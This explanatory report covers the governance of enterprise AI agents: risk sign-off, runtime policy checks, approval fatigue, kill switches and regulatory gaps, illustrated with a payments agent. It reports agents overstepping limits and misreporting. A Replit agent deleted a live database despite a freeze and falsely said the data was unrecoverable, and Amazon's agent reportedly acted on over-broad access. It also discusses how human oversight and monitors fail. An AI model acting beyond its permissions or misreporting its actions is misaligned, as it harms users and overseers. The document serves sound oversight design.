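IMDA tells organisations to decide whether they can tolerate the residual risk. In its sample division of duties, senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams build and test the agent, security staff protect it, and users report problems. The list is useful but does not assign final acceptance of the risk to a particular person. NIST's rule is clearer, and a company can adopt it by having one senior manager accept the risk of the whole agent after each department has accepted its own conditions.

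This manager needs authority over all the departments involved. According to the sponsored article *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, risk and compliance specialists at a New York roundtable in June 2026 warned that companies often name a single owner who can do little about the outcome. At the manufacturer, the chief operating officer is the lowest-ranking person with authority over procurement, finance and legal. A deputy can study the evidence for the chief operating officer, who has to sign the authorisation.

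An expiry date means somebody has to review the agent again even if nothing seems to have changed. It works best if the agent's access ends automatically on that date, because a date in a document is easy to overlook. Terminal 3's credential covers only one payroll cycle, so the agent needs a new credential to start the next cycle. Some changes should also prompt a new decision before the expiry date.

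The manufacturer's record for its payments agent could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Check supplier invoices and pay those a finance clerk has approved |
| Systems and owners | Supplier database (procurement); accounts inbox and payment system (finance); contract archive (legal) |
| Signing for the departments | Heads of procurement, finance and legal; procurement's senior clerk helped write its conditions |
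| Procurement's conditions | The agent may propose a new bank account but not enter it. An employee enters it after phoning the supplier's old number, and a second employee reviews all changes daily |
| Finance's conditions | The payment system refuses payments above €50,000 a day in total, and any payment within three working days of a change of account |
| Legal's conditions | The agent may read supplier contracts but not settlement agreements. A lawyer decides what an unclear clause means |
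| Combination reviewed | Changing an account and paying into it. The agent can no longer do both |
| Test result | 3,000 simulated frauds; no payment to an unconfirmed account |
| Residual risk | A fraudster who deceives both procurement employees could receive up to €50,000 a day until the real supplier complains |
| Accepted by | The chief operating officer, who can stop the agent at any time |
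| Expiry | The agent's access ends six months after signature |

When the forklift firm's invoice arrives with a new account number, the agent now proposes the change and waits. If the firm confirms the change on its old phone number, the €18,400 goes out at least three working days later, whereas the unrestricted agent would have paid within minutes. Most invoices involve no change of account and are paid as quickly as before.

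The line on residual risk is the most useful to the chief operating officer, because it describes a loss that could happen even if everyone follows the rules. Because it gives a figure rather than a rating such as "low", the officer can judge whether €50,000 a day is too much and, if so, demand a lower limit for recently changed accounts before signing.

### Councils, sign-off and local approval

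One way for the departments to reach a decision is through a cross-functional council, a standing group that reviews one agent after another and usually has members from security, legal and the business. It may notice that two projects need the same risky combination of permissions, which the separate project teams would miss. But agents have to wait for its meetings, and its members may know little about the systems involved. The roundtable's participants considered committee reviews necessary but pointed out that a committee does not control an agent at the moment it uses a tool. Cisco, which helped to organise the event, sells security software and could benefit from that conclusion.

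Departments can instead sign one after another, but this takes longer, and a later department can change what an earlier one approved. If procurement approves an agent because it will check each price against the contract, and legal then removes its access to contracts, the agent can no longer do the check that procurement relied on. The final version therefore has to go back to everyone who signed.

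Some organisations put a risk specialist close to the project team. The consultancy PwC describes such an arrangement in Singapore for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. The manager responsible for the use case is accountable for appropriate use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access and controls, a development team builds and monitors the agent, and subject specialists approve each draft. The advisers can influence the design before much work has gone into it, as the mixed teams in the German agencies did. However, PwC describes the risk team's role as support and advice, not a veto. PwC also sells advice on AI, and an agent that writes drafts for people to check is much less risky than one that makes payments.

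The fourth method is to write central rules and let local managers approve whatever falls within them. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels by how much they can do on their own. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects. For the highest levels, MSD also requires software that enforces its policies while the agent runs. It was still introducing this software when IMDA published the case.

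Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, applies similar rules to requests for IT support. It asks how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent therefore handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. It proposes solutions for another 30%, which an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions.

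Central rules save the most time because simple cases never reach a committee. They work less well if each department rates only its own part of an agent's work. Reading a contract looks harmless and correcting a supplier's record looks moderately risky, so an agent that does both and also makes payments might be approved as three separate, modest requests. NIST gives a system the highest rating of any of its parts, so under that rule the payments would at least determine the agent's overall rating. A company could go further and require a joint review whenever an agent can use information from one department to change something in another.

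Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, restricts its agents less closely. It runs 26 of them across almost all its functions and gives them as much information as possible, so they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade would disrupt a marketing event. But when the company built an agent for outsiders, it gave it only selected data and had employees check incoming messages. This second arrangement is the better model for the payments agent because, although that agent serves employees, it reads invoices from strangers.

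These accounts come from the companies themselves and give little evidence of which method works best. Dayos reports that its agent replaced an older IT support system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it does not report how many harmful actions its rules prevented. MSD and PwC do not give error rates or approval times from before and after they introduced their procedures.

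Without such evidence, the manufacturer can base its choice on the type of agent. Central rules are enough for an agent that looks up phone numbers in a single department. For the payments agent, the three heads should write down their conditions and then review the combinations in one meeting, and the chief operating officer should make the final decision.

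## Approval and oversight while the agent runs

The chief operating officer's signature covers the payments agent as it was when staff tested it. Before the agent's access ends after six months, an administrator may connect a new tool, the developer may replace the model with a newer version, or procurement may load 2,000 supplier records from a company the manufacturer has bought. Any of these changes can make the test results irrelevant while the signed approval still looks valid.

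An agent's task can also widen so slowly that nobody treats it as a change. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority creep. In financial firms, staff first use an agent to support decisions, then relax its confirmation requirements and raise its limits step by step. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system and the controls of a cautious pilot project, without anyone making a bad decision or deciding that it should.

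Standing permissions can spread quickly, as they did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask before running a command, but users could write rules that let some commands run without approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule written for one task also stays in force for the next, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

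### Changes that should reopen the decision

Re-authorisation is a new decision about whether an agent already in use should remain authorised. An expiry date eventually triggers this decision, but some changes should trigger it immediately.

| Change | Example for the payments agent | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The agent can now email suppliers | The IT administrator who connects it |
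| New model or instructions | The developer retires the model that staff tested | The team that maintains the agent |
| Changed data | Thousands of supplier records arrive from another company | Procurement |
| Wider task | Staff start using the agent for employees' expense claims | Finance |
| New law, contract terms or company rule | New contracts offer discounts for early payment | Legal |
| Change of people | The employee who reviews changed accounts leaves | The personnel department |
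| Unusual results | Approvers refuse far fewer payments than before | Whoever monitors the logs |

The person who sees a change often doesn't know that it matters. For example, the personnel department has no reason to think that a departing procurement employee was one of the payments agent's safeguards. The authorisation record should therefore list the people and systems that the authorisation depends on.

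Software can detect some changes by itself. Joshi and colleagues' prototype stores each decision with a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the rules in force. The manufacturer could compute a similar code from the agent's model version, instructions, tools and permissions on the day of signing, and block the agent if a code computed later doesn't match. This would not detect a new law or an employee's departure.

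A fraud may come to light only weeks later, when the real supplier complains. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, suggests watching figures that are available sooner, such as the mix of cases, the time people take to decide and how often they overrule the system. A fall in refusals is a reason to look more closely, because it may mean either that the agent has improved or that the approvers have stopped reading the requests.

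If every change needs a meeting of three department heads, staff will find ways around it. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some of their organisations applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. The manufacturer could let the chief operating officer's deputy approve changes that give the agent no new access, once the tests have been rerun automatically, and keep the joint decision for all other changes. AWS also advises companies to start with human approval, give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable, and keep the option to reduce it again.

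### One payment, checked as it happens

An up-to-date authorisation cannot settle whether a particular payment should go out today. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a check after an agent has permission but before it acts. Software outside the agent compares each proposed action with three sets of rules: the access that someone has delegated, the conditions that the agent's owner has signed, and a description of what the action does in the target system, including whether it is reversible. The software then permits the action, sends it for review or denies it.

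The manufacturer could use the same design with one set of rules for each department. Suppose the forklift firm confirms its new bank account by phone, and a procurement employee enters the number on Monday. Finance then adds a rule that a person must approve the first payment to any changed account. On Friday the agent proposes to pay the €18,400.

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The agent proposes the payment | The software records the amount, account and invoice, and marks the payment as hard to reverse |
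| 11:00 | Procurement's rules | Permit: one employee phoned the supplier and another reviewed the change |
| 11:00 | Legal's rules | Permit: the contract is in force and no clause is in doubt |
| 11:00 | Finance's rules | Review: the three-day block has ended and the day's total would be €39,400, but this is the first payment to the new account |
| 11:01 | Routing | The request goes to a finance clerk who did not approve the invoice or handle the change of account |
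| 15:00 | The clerk approves | The software checks all the rules again |

By 15:00 the agent has paid other suppliers €35,000. Another €18,400 would bring the day's total to €53,400, above the €50,000 limit, so the payment waits until Monday. The clerk's approval cannot override the limit, because in Kaul and colleagues' design an approval meets the requirement for a review but does not extend the agent's access. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) also calls for systems to repeat the authority check before carrying out a deferred action.

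The log entry should contain the proposed action, the version of each department's rules, their verdicts, the clerk's name and the outcome. Kaul and colleagues have both the agent and the checking software sign each entry, so that an auditor can later rerun the decision and compare the results.

The software can check only what people have recorded. If a procurement employee ticks the box for the phone call without making the call, procurement's rules will permit the payment. The design also assumes that no action can bypass the check. Kaul and colleagues do not claim to protect against instructions hidden in a document. A fraudulent invoice could mislead the agent into proposing a payment, but the payment would still have to satisfy the rules.

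### When the departments' rules conflict

Kaul and colleagues combine verdicts so that any department can block an action and every limit applies. If finance allows payments of €50,000 a day and procurement allows only €10,000 for the first payment to a new account, the lower limit applies to that first payment. Each new rule can only block more payments, including good ones, just as each extra approver can when approval has to be unanimous.

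Joshi and colleagues let companies rank the rules instead. In their example, an organisation prohibits the export of any regulated dataset, but a higher-ranking rule permits it only if the agent presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy.

Suppose a court has ordered the manufacturer to pay a supplier by this evening, and the supplier changed its bank account yesterday. Finance's three-day block forbids the payment. If the rules are ranked, an exception for court deadlines could override the block, provided the finance director has signed a waiver for that payment.

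| Situation | Any refusal wins | Ranked rules with a signed waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, account changed yesterday | No payment | No payment |
| Real court deadline, director signs after phoning the supplier | No payment, and the company misses the deadline | Payment |
| Fake invoice mentions a court deadline, no waiver | No payment | No payment |
| Fake invoice mentions a court deadline, director signs by mistake | No payment | The company pays the fraudster |

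The safety of ranked rules depends on who signs the waivers. It would be a mistake to let the agent decide whether an exception applies, since anyone can write "court deadline" on an invoice. A sensible compromise is to let any refusal stand unless the departments have agreed on a specific exception with a named signatory. Joshi and colleagues' prototype can apply such rankings, but it only simulates the credential check by matching the issuer's name, without verifying a signature.

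Rules can also state duties. Joshi and colleagues call theirs deontic policies, after the branch of logic that deals with permission, prohibition and obligation. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer, but it must then notify the head of information security. The system records the duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. A policy can waive a duty in stated circumstances. Joshi and colleagues note that Rego and Cedar, two widely used languages for access rules, have no built-in way to express a duty.

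Finance could let the payments agent pay a changed account on condition that the agent tells procurement within an hour. This would help with the structural secrecy between the two departments, but it would do little against fraud, because the money would be gone by the time procurement heard about it. When an action is hard to reverse, the agent has to give notice before taking it.

### Too many requests to read

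Suppose the payments agent handles 40 invoices a day and takes six actions on each. At two minutes per action, a person would need eight hours to review all 240. If the manufacturer has ten such agents, they take 2,400 actions a day, which need 80 hours of review. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day gets through 180 actions, so the manufacturer needs 14 reviewers. If it has only three, they have 27 seconds for each action.

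In practice, people approve almost every permission request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of them, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 that it missed. Using both would have blocked 89.6%.

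Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so a clerk who handles the company's money may be more careful than they were. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

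Approvers may not notice how little of a permission request they read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests. Telling approvers about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them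 review requests closely.

The information in the request may matter more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched off the requests or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. A request to run a setup script, for example, does not show what the script will do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions without checking. The clerk at the manufacturer should likewise see the old account number, the new one and the record of the phone call on one screen.

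Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that a company should ask people fewer, larger questions.

### Risk tiers, reviewer limits and planted errors

Reid and colleagues recommend letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and referring actions to a person if they are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or visible outside the company. According to Markovic, the bank Bradesco sorts whole projects in a similar way, by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a set of controls.

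When the payments agent looks up a supplier, only a log entry is needed. It can pay an account that has not changed for a year under fixed rules, and a clerk checks a daily sample of these payments. A person must approve the first payment to a changed account. If that applies to 12 of the 240 daily actions, a clerk can spend ten minutes on each and finish in two hours.

The number will not stay at 12, so Reid and colleagues also want a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agent down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers handle the extra requests by reading faster, and nobody notices the drop in quality. The company can watch for this by measuring how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how long each review takes. It can also have people make some decisions without the agent, so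 that they don't lose the skill to judge its work.

The most direct test is to plant errors. Once a day, the software could insert a false request into the clerk's queue, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account, and block the payment whatever the clerk answers. A clerk who catches 16 of 20 planted errors over 20 working days has an observed detection rate of 80%, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Some of the planted errors should be harmful combinations.

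### Stopping the agent in every department

A reviewer who detects a problem needs the power to act on it. Reid and colleagues list five such powers: stopping the agent, pausing its work, withdrawing its access to tools, undoing actions that have not yet taken effect, and switching to manual work.

The payments agent has access to four systems in three departments. If procurement suspends its account in the supplier database, the agent can still pay invoices. The company therefore needs one switch that disables the agent's identity everywhere, including for tasks already under way. Any agents that the payments agent has started must stop too, or they may keep running with nobody in charge. As a further safeguard, Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent a limited lifetime.

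The three department heads and the clerk on duty should all be able to switch the agent off, because a needless stop would only make a few payments late, whereas a delay in stopping it could cost €50,000 a day. Only the chief operating officer should be able to turn it back on. Staff also need a list of the payments that were in progress when the agent stopped, so that they do not pay a supplier twice. The company should practise this procedure before an emergency, since Knight Capital's staff made their losses worse while looking for the fault.

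### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had declared the freeze while trying out the agent, and he described the events on social media. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

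Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These were the right repairs, because the freeze had been only an instruction and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. When questioned, the agent produced an explanation that it had panicked, which may be as wrong as its claim about the lost data.

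The facts of the Amazon case are in dispute. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays the account of four sources, who said engineers had let the agent make changes without oversight and that it deleted and re-created a software environment. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Significant changes normally needed approval from several people. But according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, the agent had inherited the access of the engineer in charge, which was broader than intended, so its action did not trigger that requirement.

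Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It added that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

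In both accounts, someone had too much access. Amazon is right that a person with that access could have deleted the environment, but this does not show that a person would have. By adding peer review, Amazon addressed the missing approval as well as the faulty access settings. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report, based on internal documents, that Amazon had held a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents". AI-assisted changes were one of several factors.

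### Tracing an outcome to an agent, a principal and an owner

To assign responsibility for an incident, investigators have to establish which agent acted, on whose authority, and who was accountable for the agent. At the manufacturer, a complete log would show that the payments agent sent the €18,400, that it acted for finance on an invoice a named clerk had approved, and that the chief operating officer had accepted the risk of using the agent.

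An agent's actions cannot be reliably traced to a principal if agents share a login, or if an agent works for several people and the log does not record whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues note that existing technical standards can close these gaps, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

Investigators need records of shared files as well as a log of messages between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 where several agents shared a chat and a file system. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on the agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Because the error spread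 through the file, investigators had to know who created it and on what evidence.

Even a complete log may not show whether a decision was good. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that staff followed a process from evidence that lets an outsider judge whether the process was adequate. "Approved at 15:00" is evidence of the first kind. To judge the approval, an auditor would need to know what the clerk saw, which rules applied and how long the clerk took. Solozobov concedes that even with these details, records alone cannot distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one, which is another reason to plant errors.

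Sometimes no single step is decisive, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. Suppose procurement persuades dozens of suppliers to offer a 2% discount for early payment, and legal adds the discount to their contracts. The agent reads the new clauses and pays each invoice as soon as it can, at about €40,000 a day. In 15 working days it pays out €600,000 that finance had expected to pay two months later. The company then has to borrow to pay wages, even though each discount was worth having and each payment was within the limit.

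Reid and colleagues conclude that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participants collectively. They therefore advise companies to assign accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. The chief operating officer would have to explain why the agent had a daily limit but no monthly one, and why no one had reopened the authorisation in response to the new contract terms.

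## When the agent also crosses regulators and other firms' platforms

At the manufacturer, the chief operating officer can settle a dispute between procurement and finance, and can switch off the payments agent in every system it uses. Regulators and outside firms can leave the same gaps between them as departments do, but they usually have no common superior who could close them. An agent that serves a bank's customers may come under several regulators, each responsible for part of what it does. An agent that logs in to another firm's website also needs that firm's consent.

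### Wirecard

On 22 June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. The European Commission asked ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, to examine how the German authorities had supervised the company's accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) describes a two-tier system. An independent panel, FREP, examined companies' accounts first. BaFin, the state financial regulator, usually stepped in only at the end, though it could take over earlier if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. The information BaFin requested and FREP supplied was too imprecise for BaFin to judge whether it should have such doubts.

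Each body also relied on the other to notice trouble. Journalists had published allegations against Wirecard for years, but FREP did not choose to examine the company's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017, and BaFin did not ask it to. ESMA later recommended that BaFin stop relying solely on FREP's review of the press. Confidentiality rules sometimes kept BaFin and FREP from exchanging information efficiently. These rules also prevented the body that oversees auditors from telling either of them when it found violations by an auditor.

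BaFin also had internal silos. Some of its teams knew of a complaint that should have raised suspicions about Wirecard's accounting, but they did not pass it to the team responsible for accounts because they thought it concerned only them. The accounts team also missed relevant articles, including some that were followed by sharp drops in Wirecard's share price.

Neither BaFin nor FREP could order a forensic investigation of fraud. If they suspected a crime, they had to notify the public prosecutor, who could order one. Both thought they needed strong evidence before notifying the prosecutor, and ESMA doubted that they had the power to collect it. BaFin notified the prosecutor on 18 June 2020, after Wirecard's auditor reported forged bank confirmations and a week before the company filed for insolvency.

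ESMA looked only at the supervision of Wirecard's accounts, but responsibility for supervising the rest of the group was also divided. BaFin supervised the group's bank but had classed the parent as a technology company. When Wirecard collapsed, BaFin and the regional government of Lower Bavaria each denied that it was responsible for supervising the parent on money laundering.

ESMA found that BaFin and FREP both had enough skilled people on the case, so a shortage of staff does not explain the failure. Poor judgement explains part of it. FREP examined the 2014 accounts, and ESMA thought it should have been more sceptical when allegations appeared during that examination. But the confidentiality rules, which an ESMA review had criticised in 2017, were still an obstacle three years later. Germany has since abolished the two-tier system and made BaFin solely responsible.

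### Northern Rock

Britain's arrangements for a failing bank looked clearer on paper. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised individual banks, had agreed their roles in writing. In exceptional cases the Treasury decided whether to authorise a rescue, according to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending (NAO, 2009).

On 14 September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock announced that the Treasury had authorised an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, which followed a parliamentary inquiry.

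NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* records that in 2004, three years before the bank's crisis, the three authorities identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing financial institution. They did some work on these gaps but did not consider it a priority. The agreement made one authority responsible for deciding on a rescue, but all three were responsible for preparing for one. Dennis Thompson's proposal for the problem of many hands, to give a named person the job of finding and fixing such defects, would have suited this case. The Committee similarly wanted a deputy governor of the Bank of England to be head of financial stability.

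Divided authority explains the handling of the crisis better than its cause. The Committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible, because they had relied too heavily on borrowing from the financial markets. The FSA alone supervised Northern Rock, and the Committee also accused it of "a substantial failure of regulation", according to The Independent. Parliament later abolished the FSA and gave the supervision of banks' soundness to the Bank of England.

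### Five sets of rules for one bank agent

A bank's customer service agent can come under more authorities than Northern Rock did. Suppose a large bank uses one agent for customers in the European Union and the United States. When a customer asks for a higher credit card limit, the agent reads the account history, gets a score from a statistical credit model, and raises the limit.

| Rules | What they require | Who applies them |
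|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A lawful reason to use the data, and a right to human review if software alone makes a decision with significant effects | Data protection authorities |
| Consumer protection law | An offer that does not mislead the customer about its cost | Consumer authorities and courts |
| Financial conduct rules | A check that the customer can afford the credit | Financial regulators |
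| EU AI Act | Human oversight and logs for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and notice to customers that they are dealing with AI | Usually the financial regulator, where a bank uses the system |
| US guidance on model risk | Testing and monitoring of the credit model, but not of the agent | Federal banking agencies |

The EU is still phasing in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring of individuals.

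Data protection law and the AI Act both call for a human who can change the outcome. Data protection law lets the customer request a review afterwards, while the AI Act concerns oversight of the system in use. One well-trained reviewer at the bank could do both jobs, but adding a person at the end may not be enough. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Having an employee approve whatever the score suggests would not change that.

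Other duties conflict. Suppose the agent blocks a payment because it looks like money laundering, and the customer asks why. Data protection law generally favours an explanation, but money-laundering law forbids the bank to reveal that it has reported the customer. A lawyer can resolve the conflict, because the law allows exceptions to the right to an explanation in such cases, but must do so in advance if the agent is to answer within seconds.

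The rules may also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account could ask the agent to raise the credit limit, add a new payee and then transfer the money. The conduct regulator would ask whether the customer could afford the credit, and the data protection authority would ask whether the bank had protected the customer's data. Payment rules require the bank to confirm the customer's identity. Each authority could approve its own part, or find a fault in it, without asking why a single agent could carry out all three steps.

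### Agents and the April 2026 guidance

The gap in the table's last row is deliberate. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of mathematical models with SR 26-2, which is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI are still covered, so when the bank's agent raises a credit limit, the guidance applies to the score but not to the agent's use of it.

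Agents are still subject to supervision. Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. Including agents in SR 26-2 would not have created binding rules, because the agencies do not criticise a bank for departing from it, even on the models it covers. They can still act if a bank breaks the law or manages its models unsafely.

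A bank can also apply parts of the guidance voluntarily. The guidance advises banks to assess the risk of their models together as well as individually, including how the models depend on one another and on the same data. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who understand a model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. Anyone reviewing the payments agent's combined permissions would need the same understanding, independence and standing. The procurement analyst who spots a changed account but cannot stop a payment has the understanding and perhaps the independence, but lacks the standing.

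The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask the industry about generative and agentic AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned, and noted that countries' approaches were increasingly diverging. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

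The OCC then partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its examiners. Since an executive order that autumn, the US government has used "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents as well as very advanced systems. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic AI.

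The OCC framework bases risk on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that examiners may consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how broad the agent's permissions are and how systems depend on one another. The last two come closest to covering combination harms. Banks may also name an accountable owner for each use. But the law firm notes that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, so it mainly helps them predict an examiner's questions.

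It also doesn't reach most American banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of them (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and in September the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners. If a banking group owns both a national and a state bank, two sets of examiners could therefore classify the same agent differently. The federal agencies excluded agents, but state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, want Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

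### Standards for agents

A common technical standard would help, because several regulators could refer to it even if their legal duties differ. NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In June, Joshi and colleagues took the initiative as a sign that such standards were still being written. The NIST centre in charge has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

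NIST's recent publications suggest that the work is still at an early stage. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed as the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and receive authority. Such design principles are useful to engineers, but a bank cannot yet show an examiner a certificate that its agent meets them.

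Even a finished standard may leave much of the work to the company. Joshi and colleagues cite AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that requires controls to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but does not specify how software should enforce them. For the payments agent, someone would still have to decide that changing an account and paying into it is an unauthorised combination.

### What cooperation can and cannot settle

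Some regulators have set up joint bodies to deal with overlaps in their rules. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the FCA and the regulators for data protection, competition and communications. In April 2024 it began a pilot advice service that let companies get one joint answer to a question involving several of these regulators. In October 2025 it asked companies where agentic AI ran into unclear or conflicting rules.

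A joint answer saves the bank from taking the same question to four offices and reconciling their replies. It also exposes any conflict before the agent goes live. But the forum has no legal powers, and the pilot's advice was informal and did not bind its members. The forum cannot authorise an agent, waive a data protection duty because a conduct rule seems more important, or decide which regulator should act after a loss. The PRA, which supervises the bank's financial soundness, is not a member. A company can rank its departments' rules and name a person to approve exceptions, but only a legislature or a court can do that for regulators.

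The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have gone further in their technical advice. According to Joshi and colleagues, the agencies recommend in joint guidance on agents that the rules be checked each time an agent uses a tool, not only when it starts. The agencies also want a lasting record of what an agent did and on whose authority. They may find it easier to agree on this than financial and data protection regulators do, because security agencies share one aim and do not have to weigh it against privacy or access to credit.

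*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), sets out ten voluntary practices, including telling affected parties and the government about incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may apply to companies that use such agents. The advice defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that breach the operator's limits. If a fraudster's invoice leads the payments agent to change a bank account, an attacker has directed the action, so the loss would fall outside the definition. The early-payment discounts that drained the manufacturer's cash would also fall outside it, because every payment was within the limits.

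Three agencies agreed on a single text for SR 26-2, which spares banks from having to follow three different ones. They also agreed to leave agents out of it. Joint bodies tend to settle first what their members can agree on, and may leave the hardest questions for later.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

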